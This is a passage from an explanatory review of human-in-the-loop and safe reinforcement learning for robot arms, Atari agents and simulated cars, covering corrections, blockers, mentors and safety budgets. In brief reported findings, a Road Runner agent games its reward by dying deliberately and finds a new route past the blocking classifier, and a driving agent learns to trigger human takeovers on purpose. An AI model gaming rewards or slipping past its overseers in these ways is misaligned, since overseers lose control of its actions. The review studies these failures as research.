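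The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which are stored in the demo buffer. Next, the robot starts to practise, choosing ten actions a second, and its experience is stored in a separate RL buffer. Each time the software updates the policy, it draws half of its examples from each buffer.

This gives human examples a lot of weight. An attempt at inserting a memory card lasts at most 100 steps, so 20 demonstrations contain at most 2,000 steps, while the RL buffer receives 32,000 over the whole of training. If the operator never stepped in, each demonstrated step would by the end be at least

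32,000 / 2,000 = 16

times as likely to appear in an update as one of the robot's own.

While the robot practises, the operator watches and takes over if it gets stuck or is heading for a position from which it can't recover. The software stores the operator's actions in both buffers, so corrections get extra weight too. It stores the robot's own actions only in the RL buffer. At first the operator steps in often, sometimes for long stretches. The corrections become less frequent and shorter as training goes on, and by the end the operator doesn't step in at all. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

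### Why corrections help

A robot that is rewarded only for completing a task must first complete it by chance. Suppose the glass-shelving arm has to grip, lift and place a glass, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. It will complete all three in one attempt in a thousand. If a trainer corrects the grip and hands back control, only two steps are left to chance, and the arm succeeds in one attempt in a hundred. These numbers are invented, but Luo and colleagues make the general point that the experience a robot needs grows with the number of possible situations and actions and with the length of the task, until training on a real machine becomes impractical.

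Demonstrations also make a robot less dependent on finding the right actions by chance, but a skilled operator rarely makes a beginner's mistakes. Twenty good demonstrations may never include a crooked grip, so an arm that grips a glass crookedly has no example of how to recover. Corrections supply such examples because they start from the robot's own mistakes.

A robot could also learn from corrections by copying them, with no reward at all. HG-DAgger, an imitation method, does this, but the robot then tends to copy the operator's hesitations as well. In HIL-SERL, the corrections are examples of what can happen, and the reward determines which actions are worth repeating. The discount factor also favours speed. For the memory card it was 0.97 per step, and the trained robot took 4.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for an imitation policy. At ten steps a second, the success at the end is worth

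0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23 for the faster robot and 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08 for the slower one

when the attempt begins. The algorithm therefore has a reason to prefer quick insertions even if the operator never made one. The robots also learned to recover from trouble. When the researchers forced a gripper open in the middle of a task, the robot grasped the object again, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its own exploration during training.

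### A hundred successes in a hundred trials

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on twelve individual tasks, with 100 trials each, and it succeeded every time. Eleven of the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn, and the timing belt task took 6 hours. The robots also assembled a complete shelf in all ten attempts by running three of the learned policies in sequence.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time, hours | HIL-SERL, successes in 100 | Imitation, successes in 100 |
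|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 100 | 95 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 100 | 79 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 100 | 46 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 100 | 41 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100 | 29 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 100 | 8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 100 | 2 |

A policy that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 100 trials, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate that would matter to a factory inserting thousands of memory cards a day.

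The reported training times include resets, pauses and computing. Training on the timing belt took 108,000 steps, which at ten steps a second is three hours of movement, half of the reported six hours. In five of the twelve tasks, including the timing belt, a person reset the equipment by hand between attempts, so the operator had work even when the robot needed no correction.

Imitation averaged 49.7% across the tasks. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL and tried to match the number of corrections. The comparison shows that a robot benefits more from a person's help when it also has a reward, but not whether the robot needed that help.

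### What the ablation leaves open

To find out whether it did, Luo and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They used three of the tasks:

| Version | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
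| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version with no human help is the closest to conventional reinforcement learning, and it never succeeded. This result can't be used to calculate how much faster people make learning, because a robot still at 0% when training stops has no measured time to acceptable performance. It might have succeeded with more training, or it might never have. The 48% for the memory card is just as hard to interpret, because that robot had clearly learned something and might have kept improving.

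Luo and colleagues report how long HIL-SERL trained on each task, but not how long the other versions trained. If all the versions trained for the same time, the table shows that HIL-SERL was ahead at the end of that time. If the versions without corrections trained for less time, part of HIL-SERL's lead could come from its extra training.

Flipping adds little to the case for corrections, because the robot learned it perfectly from 200 demonstrations and the reward, without corrections. It is also unclear whether HIL-SERL itself used any corrections for flipping. Luo and colleagues call interventions "challenging and undesirable" in both flipping and the Jenga task. They state that the Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations without live corrections, but they don't say this of the flipping robot. Both movements are quick, and a Jenga attempt lasts at most two seconds, so an operator has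 little time to step in. The ablation's evidence for corrections therefore comes from the memory card and dashboard tasks.

On those two tasks, the version without corrections had ten times as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL usually gets, so a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain that version's poor results. But HIL-SERL took more of the operator's time. Luo and colleagues assume roughly 10 seconds per trajectory, so 200 demonstrations would take about 33 minutes, not counting resets. An operator who watched all of HIL-SERL's training would have spent 1.5 hours on the memory card and 2 hours on the dashboard. The learning algorithm mattered too. IBRL, another method that combines reward with the same number of demonstrations, reached 75% on the memory card without corrections, though it also scored 0% on the dashboard.

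The AutoSERL experiments provide a cleaner comparison, in which Liu and colleagues gave HIL-SERL and SERL, its predecessor without corrections, the same number of demonstrations. HIL-SERL mastered the USB stick in 6 minutes, while SERL was failing more than half the time after 8. If SERL would have needed more than 8 minutes, corrections made learning at least 1.33 times as fast (8/6). For the plug and the drawer, SERL was at 0 out of 50 when HIL-SERL reached 50, so the ratio is known only to be greater than 1.

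Learning curves can't settle the question either, because success during training includes attempts that the operator rescued. Suppose a robot succeeds by itself 40% of the time and the operator rescues 80% of its other attempts. The curve then shows

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88

so the robot appears to have passed a threshold of 85% when it is less than halfway there. Luo and colleagues mention this problem for HG-DAgger, but it applies equally to the early part of HIL-SERL's own curves. It matters less towards the end, when the operator has stopped stepping in. An experimenter who wants the time to threshold has to pause training regularly and test the robot without help.

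### When a rescue teaches the wrong lesson

Rescues can also mislead the robot. Suppose the glass-shelving arm makes a bad move at step 55, the trainer takes over at step 60, and the glass reaches the shelf at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.98, the reward passes back through the trainer's actions and gives the bad move a value of

0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40

A robot arm may learn to make a mistake because a trainer always fixes it. If the trainer stops the arm from dropping a glass, for example, the move that nearly caused the drop can get credit for the later success, although it would have been worth 0 without the trainer. Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the estimated values and can make learning unstable. *ReF-HIL* (2026) reports that success after a human recovery can raise the value of the mistakes that came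 before it.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a modification of HIL-SERL that tries to remove the undeserved credit. PACT first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps shortly before a takeover, the software marks the stretch after the drop as a probable mistake, ending when progress resumes or the person takes over.

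The software then compares the robot's intended action at the takeover with the one the person chose. The person evidently thought the robot's action was worse, so if the robot's value estimates rank it higher, they must be wrong by at least

A = max[Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0]

PACT subtracts up to this amount, A, from the learning targets for the marked steps. It subtracts all of A at the last step but only about 5% of it at the first, because the steps just before the takeover are more likely to have caused it. If the estimates already rank the person's action above the robot's, A is zero and PACT leaves the credit for the earlier mistakes unchanged, even if it is too high. A separate term moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

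On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT. The biggest improvement was in an assembly task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and the average run from 80.7 minutes to 63.0. The two methods finished at different success rates, so the run times don't show how long each took to reach the same level. With 30 minutes per run on an insertion task, PACT reached 90% success, compared with 60% without the credit adjustment and 80% without the term that moves the policy towards the person's action.

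PACT seems to overcompensate, though. Relative to the reward that followed, HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the marked steps by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger in four of the five tasks. The underestimate may not be a fault, because the reward that followed a mistake was partly due to the person, and the mistake's true value was presumably lower.

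### Corrections that end exploration too soon

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, address another side effect of corrections. They measure how varied a policy's choices are by its entropy, which is high when the robot still tries many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy has to fall as the robot learns, but if it falls too early the robot settles on a mediocre method. They estimate the effect of a training example as

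change in entropy ≈ −η Cov[log π(a|s), π(a|s) A(s, a)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average, and η is the learning rate. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy falls when the policy's likely actions are also the better ones, because learning makes those actions even more likely.

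E2HiL excludes an example from the policy update if its estimated effect is among the smallest 5% or the largest 10% in its batch. In one task, human corrections had on average about fifty times the effect of the robot's own actions, and most of the examples that E2HiL discarded came from people. This large effect may explain both why corrections are so useful early on and why they can cut exploration short.

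Deng and colleagues tested E2HiL on ten real tasks and report 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions than earlier human-in-the-loop methods. The 24.9% is hard to interpret. On four tasks, E2HiL improved on HIL-SERL's success rate by 45% in relative terms. On the other six, success rose by 17.5 percentage points, from 66.7% to 84.2%. On two of those six, the researchers also added E2HiL to another method, ConRFT, and gained 6.6 points. The headline figure matches an average of all three, weighted by the number of tasks:

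(4 × 45 + 6 × 17.5 + 2 × 6.6) / 12 ≈ 24.9

This adds relative gains to percentage points, which are different units. The 17.5-point gain on six tasks is easier to understand. On those tasks, people still controlled 50.0% of the training steps with E2HiL, compared with 59.4% with HIL-SERL.

Both teams' results show that changing the software can help a robot learn more from the same kind of correction. Neither team compared its method with a robot trained without human help, so the results don't add to the evidence that corrections beat learning from reward alone.

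### HIL-SERL in other hands

These later experiments also serve as partial replications, because the researchers ran HIL-SERL themselves for comparison.

| Source | Real-robot tasks | HIL-SERL's success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 | 100% on every task |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | 6 | 100% on every task |
| *UniIntervene* | 5 | 81% on average |
| Deng and colleagues (E2HiL) | 6 | 66.7% on average |
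| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 5 | 58.0% on average |

*AutoSERL* comes closest to an independent confirmation, although its experiments kept the objects in the same place every time. *UniIntervene* adds a program that determines when to intervene, which raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%.

The three weaker results are not independent. Ziwei Wang of Nanyang Technological University is a senior author of both E2HiL and PACT, and *UniIntervene* appears to come from the same group. The tasks differed from Luo's, and researchers who want to show an improvement have little reason to tune the older method as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, an engineer who uses HIL-SERL on a new task shouldn't count on 100%.

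The operators may also have differed in skill. *GAINS* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume reliable corrections, while real ones are often late, inconsistent or noisy. An expert who has spent months with a system probably corrects it better than a first-time operator.

### The operator's time

Multiplying the share of steps under human control by the run time gives a rough estimate of how long the operator controlled the robot. Across PACT's five tasks, this estimate averages about 40 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 24 with PACT. Both figures are probably a little high, because run time may include pauses when nobody was moving the robot.

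*SHaRe-RL* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to teach robots industrial assembly tasks. The operator presses a button to take control and can also deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot learns to recover from them. This makes good use of an experienced worker's knowledge but takes up more of that worker's time.

*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time directly, though only in simulation. The robot had to fit a prefabricated window into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. It learned from recorded demonstrations, a reward for seating the window correctly, and an installer who took over when it was about to get stuck. In two experiments, it reached 95% success after about 0.5 and 1.5 hours, and it finished at 100% after 3 hours.

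The installer took over for a total of 12 minutes in one experiment and 15 in the other, or 7% to 8% of the training time, not counting the demonstrations recorded beforehand. A construction firm could easily underestimate its wage bill from these figures, because somebody has to watch the robot to know when to take over. An installer who spends 15 minutes at the controls may be on duty for three hours.

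## Mistakes made while learning, and whether a human can prevent them

An operator who takes over from a robot arm shortens training, as in HIL-SERL, and may also prevent damage to whatever the arm is holding. How much preventing the damage matters depends on whether it could have been repaired.

### Two kinds of mistake

An agent that breaks a glass while learning can make up for it by breaking fewer later, but it can't make up for an injury that way. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. If a car is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while other poor choices, such as driving too slowly, are only sub-optimal.

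An agent can learn faster and still cause worse accidents. Suppose two conventional agents learn to shelve glasses in a kitchen where people walk past (the figures are invented). The first swings its arm quickly and reaches 90% success after 200 attempts, having broken 50 glasses and hit 2 people. The second moves slowly and needs 600 attempts, breaking 150 glasses but hitting nobody. If the penalty is 1 point for breaking a glass and 10 for hitting a person, the first agent loses 70 points and the second 150, so the first does better on both speed and cumulative reward. The second earns the higher reward only if the penalty for hitting a person is more than 50. A fixed limit on injuries avoids having to choose that penalty.

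*CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks with safety limits, compares several learning algorithms by how far they exceed the limit during training. One of them, P3O, learned faster than two standard rivals on five of eight tasks but had the most violations on all tasks but one. When a simulated humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, P3O's average cost during training was more than twice the permitted amount. All but one of the algorithms broke that limit while learning, but all kept to it by the end, so the final results alone would not show these violations.

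Rare accidents also add up. If each attempt has a chance p of a serious accident, the chance of at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious accident on each attempt has a 63% chance of at least one over 1,000 attempts. To bring that down to 1%, the chance per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

### Before the act or after it

A trainer can reduce these numbers in three ways. One is to judge the agent's action afterwards, which discourages the agent from repeating a mistake but cannot prevent the first accident. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

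Another way to reduce mistakes is to give the agent a better start, for example with demonstrations. An agent that begins by imitating a careful person will try fewer dangerous things. But it won't imitate perfectly, and any difference from what the person would do can lead to an unsafe action. Trial and error after imitation can also bring dangerous behaviour back.

The third method is to block a dangerous action or take over before it does harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent would try 100 dangerous actions while learning and a good start reduces that to 20. A trainer who stops 95% of them leaves 5 accidents without the good start and 1 with it, so the methods work well together. Blocking alone prevents every accident only if the trainer never misses a dangerous action.

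### Four hours of Pong

Saunders and colleagues tested blocking on three Atari games. An Atari agent can lose millions of times without doing any harm, so the researchers treated certain outcomes as catastrophic. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

Saunders and Sastry watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and could replace a dangerous action with a safe one before it reached the game. The agent also received a penalty for attempting the dangerous action. Their decisions were used to train the Blocker, a neural network, to recognise the actions they would have stopped. The researchers set it to block any action with even a small estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, because a missed catastrophe is worse than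 an unnecessary block. The Blocker then took over from them and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the person and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Blocker for Pong also worked on other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

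A comparison agent received the penalties but nobody blocked it, which amounts to judging actions afterwards. It had far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but the number kept rising in all three games. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. The researchers measured how often a trained agent still attempted the forbidden move:

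| Agent's behaviour | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. A trainer who stops supervising once the agent seems to have learned to avoid the move may therefore be stopping too early.

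Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy part of the level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. At that lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times over 16 million frames.

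The human time was modest only because the tasks were easy. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames seen for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But the agent tried the forbidden move often at first. Had it already learned to avoid the zone mostly, ρ would have been about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. So a good start, which reduces accidents, makes it much more expensive to train a replacement for the person. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers expected at least a year of watching.

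### What a blocker can't catch

A person can block an action only if there is time. The Pong overseers needed 0.8 seconds for one frame, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 11 metres in that time, before anyone touches the brake. Researchers can't slow traffic down as they can a game, and slowing a computer task may also make learning too slow to be practical.

To prevent a mistake, a trainer must also step in while some action can still avert it. Saunders and colleagues chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a person can prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. A trainer would need to understand the game well enough to intervene before anything looked wrong.

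The trainer won't recognise some dangers. A supervisor who doesn't know that a chemical is toxic will let a laboratory robot spill it, and a classifier trained on that supervisor's decisions will allow the same spill. Even two researchers watching for one simple event in Road Runner made labelling mistakes that mattered.

### A person at the wheel

Driving is a natural test for human intervention, since learner drivers already sit beside someone who can take over. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used MetaDrive, a simulator with traffic, cones and other obstacles, because tests in a real car could have endangered the participants. In the paper's method, HACO, a person watches with hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take control.

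HACO doesn't use a programmed reward. During a takeover, the software records what the person did and what the agent would have done, then raises the estimated value of the first and lowers that of the second. There is also a cost for making the person step in:

C = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, each treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. If the agent was already braking and turning the right way, the penalty is close to 0. The method needs this allowance because people take over late, sometimes when the agent has begun to correct its mistake. With a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover, the agent learned not to move. With no penalty, it learned to trigger takeovers by driving straight at the edge of the road.

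*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, PVP. It gives the person's actions a value of +1 and the rejected actions −1, then passes these values back to earlier steps much as Q-learning does with rewards. It also removes random variation from the agent's driving, because trainers found a jittery car tiring to watch and hard to correct in time.

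In the table below, TD3, SAC and PPO are conventional algorithms. The SAC and PPO agents in the first study lost reward for each crash. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO are constrained methods, which are designed to keep crashes below a limit.

| Source | Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Success in tests | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HACO, steering wheel | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
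| Li and colleagues | SAC | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | PPO | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% | 3.41 |
| Li and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues | CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 21% | 1.71 |
| Peng and colleagues | PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Peng and colleagues | HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% | 1.65 |
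| Peng and colleagues | TD3 | 1 million | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% | 0.47 |

HACO reached about the same success rate as SAC with 1/92 as many crashes. Training took 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps.

Most of the difference comes from the shorter training, though. SAC took 33 times as many steps and crashed 2.8 times as often per step. PVP crashed slightly more often per step than TD3. The person may still have prevented some crashes, because TD3's average includes a long period when it could already drive, and it presumably crashed more in its first 40,000 steps. There is also a limit to how many crashes a person can prevent in this traffic. When someone drove alone with a keyboard for 30,000 steps to record demonstrations, the car crashed 39 times, or 1.3 times per 1,000 steps.

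A person who prevents crashes during training doesn't necessarily produce a safer driver. After training, PVP's agent crashed 0.90 times per test episode and TD3's 0.47. At those rates, PVP's extra crashes would cancel out the 1,663 it avoided during training after about 3,900 episodes. TD3's agent reached its destination less often, so it may have driven less far per episode, but HACO also did no better than SAC after training.

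The results also depend on the input device and on how the trainer intervenes. HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 14% when Peng and colleagues ran it with a keyboard, apparently in a single run. Li and colleagues used one trainer per experiment, and success dropped to 40% when that trainer stepped in less often but for longer. Their agents also learned to be over-cautious, driving slowly and giving way too often at junctions, because trainers usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

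Both teams also ran tests in other simulators. In CARLA, HACO learned as much from 8,000 steps as PPO did from 500,000, although both succeeded only 35% of the time in a new town. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP needed 16 minutes and 1,200 steps of human driving to do as well as TD3 did after 300,000 steps. All crashes in these studies were simulated, and an episode could contain several. The studies therefore measured how often cars crash, but included no crash serious enough to end the experiment.

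Later work has tried to reduce the burden on the driver. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), on human-supervised learning for real-world driving, warns that constant oversight demands a lot of operators and makes the approach hard to scale. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds penalties for violations and takeovers, and replays the most worrying moments more often. It reports better safety and less operator effort than conventional, constrained and earlier human-supervised methods, again in MetaDrive and CARLA.

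### When the agent has to ask

None of these experiments guarantees that another accident won't happen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when such a guarantee is possible. It defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm.

An agent that learns only by trying things can't be guaranteed to avoid irreversible mistakes. If there is a pit behind one of two unmarked doors, the agent may find it only by falling in. Guarantees for conventional reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, or that someone resets it after each attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) notes that some guarantees also compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its past mistakes, so an agent permanently stuck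 in a pit counts as performing perfectly.

Even a falling accident rate may not be enough. Suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Its chance of getting through T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

Over 1,000 steps the average risk is only 0.65% per step, and it keeps falling towards zero as T grows. But the agent has 1 chance in 1,001 of surviving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and define regret as

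R = (mentor's chance of getting through all T steps) − (agent's chance)

The mentor is a person whom the agent can ask what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of success minus the agent's, so if the mentor would succeed with probability 99% and the agent with 95%, the regret is 0.04. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of decisions grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of them.

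A mentor alone doesn't make this possible. The proof also assumes that advice carries over to similar situations, which the researchers call local generalisation. If x is the present situation and x′ an earlier one, then using the mentor's advice for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as good for a 3.1-millimetre spot that is otherwise alike. The agent must be able to tell how similar two situations are. It must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the absence of catastrophes.

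The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor. At each step, the agent picks a policy and takes the action it recommends if the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random occasionally, to keep improving the weights. Learning the mentor's policy keeps the number of mistakes down, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

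Under these assumptions, the total regret and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. But they may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the agent is guaranteed to get down to asking one question every ten steps after a million steps if n = 1, but only after 10⁴² steps if n = 10. A camera image has thousands of numbers, so the guarantee has little practical value for a robot with a camera, though a real agent might do much better than this worst-case bound.

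The assumption about learnable policies is also necessary. To show this, Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide the situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that advice about one doesn't help with the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere the agent has to guess, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

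An agent that does nothing may avoid catastrophe, but it isn't useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it again asks for help less and less often. Plaut and his co-authors believe this may be the first proof of its kind.

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be about as dangerous as that mentor. In the model, time also stops while the agent waits for an answer, which is more realistic for a medical decision than for a car skidding on ice. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent yields control to a mentor at random times and whenever its expected future reward falls below a set level, but this also requires a mentor who is ready to take over.

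An agent without a mentor can still be cautious. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies irreparable costs in a simpler setting with no mentor and proves two impossibility results about how much caution is necessary and what it can achieve. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero as long as situations keep coming from the same distribution.

### Learning within a safety budget

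The main alternative to a human trainer is constrained reinforcement learning. The engineer writes a cost function as well as a reward function, for example assigning a cost of 1 to a crash, and sets a limit d on the expected cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit.

Many of these methods exceed the budget while they learn, as the driving results and *CRAX* show. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to agents underestimating future costs and therefore trying actions that are more dangerous than they seem. Their method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them, which significantly reduced violations without much loss of reward.

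Some recent methods do much better. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe SOOPER, which starts with a safe but unambitious policy, learned in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the software checks whether

cost so far + cautious estimate of the cost to come < d

The cost estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then hands over to the safe policy. The estimate is higher where the agent's model of the world is less certain. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated cost of 3, but the safe policy takes over if the estimate is 5. The agent also practises inside its own model, where an attempt ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, so it learns to avoid takeovers if it can get more reward by acting on its own.

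In one set of simulated tests, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five tasks and did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within budget. Wendl and colleagues also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, the car finished with about twice the reward of its starting policy, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout. The car made 60 decisions a second, too many for a person to check each one.

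*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports close to zero violations during training without a human trainer. In simulated air hockey, faster play could still cause small violations because the model of the robot left out details of its motors and controller.

These results weaken the claim by Saunders and colleagues that only a human overseer could prevent all catastrophes, though they made it in 2017 and about agents that don't build a model of their environment. They suggested that agents with such a model might avoid a danger without ever trying it, as chemists avoid dangerous substances that nobody has been exposed to.

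The new methods need a different kind of help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that earlier guarantees of this type assumed a safe policy known in advance, regular resets and costs that the agent can observe. SOOPER relies on all three. Its proof also requires the best policy to cost strictly less than the budget, so it doesn't cover a budget of zero, and a budget for average cost still allows an occasional accident. Someone must also list the dangers beforehand. A person watching a race car would try to stop it if a child ran onto the track, but nothing in SOOPER would make the car stop if the cost function covered only its distance from tyres, which a camera can measure.

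## How good and how costly human trainers are

Human trainers may notice dangers that no cost function covers, but they get tired, change their standards and expect to be paid. They also differ in skill, as the best and worst Mountain Car trainers and *GUIDE*'s 50 participants showed. Even a skilled trainer's feedback can teach the wrong behavior if the software misinterprets it.

### Praise that depends on the learner

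TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each situation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Participants had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. The bad dog walked across the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

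Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. These were their ratings for the first step of the third round:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers usually praised a step if the dog had been bad before and punished the same step if it hadn't. Individual ratings varied widely, but those in the "bad" group differed significantly from those in each of the other groups. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which could be due to fatigue. Fatigue can't explain the difference between these groups, because their sessions were equally long.

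Suppose the glass-shelving arm can drop a glass, leave it on the edge of the shelf or set it down squarely, and that these results are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A trainer who compares each action with the arm's usual behaviour gives feedback equal to the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average value of what the arm currently does in that situation.

| What the arm usually does | Feedback for dropping | Feedback for the edge | Feedback for setting down squarely |
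|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the glass | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Leaves it on the edge | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Sets it down squarely | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

While the arm still drops most glasses, it tries leaving them on the edge, which earns 0.5, and setting them down squarely, which earns 1. It then settles on setting them down squarely, and the trainer's feedback for this falls to 0. A learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward, and silence as a reward of 0, lowers its estimate for the correct action. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 over the next four perfect placements. The arm then goes back to leaving glasses on the edge, which it still rates at 0.5.

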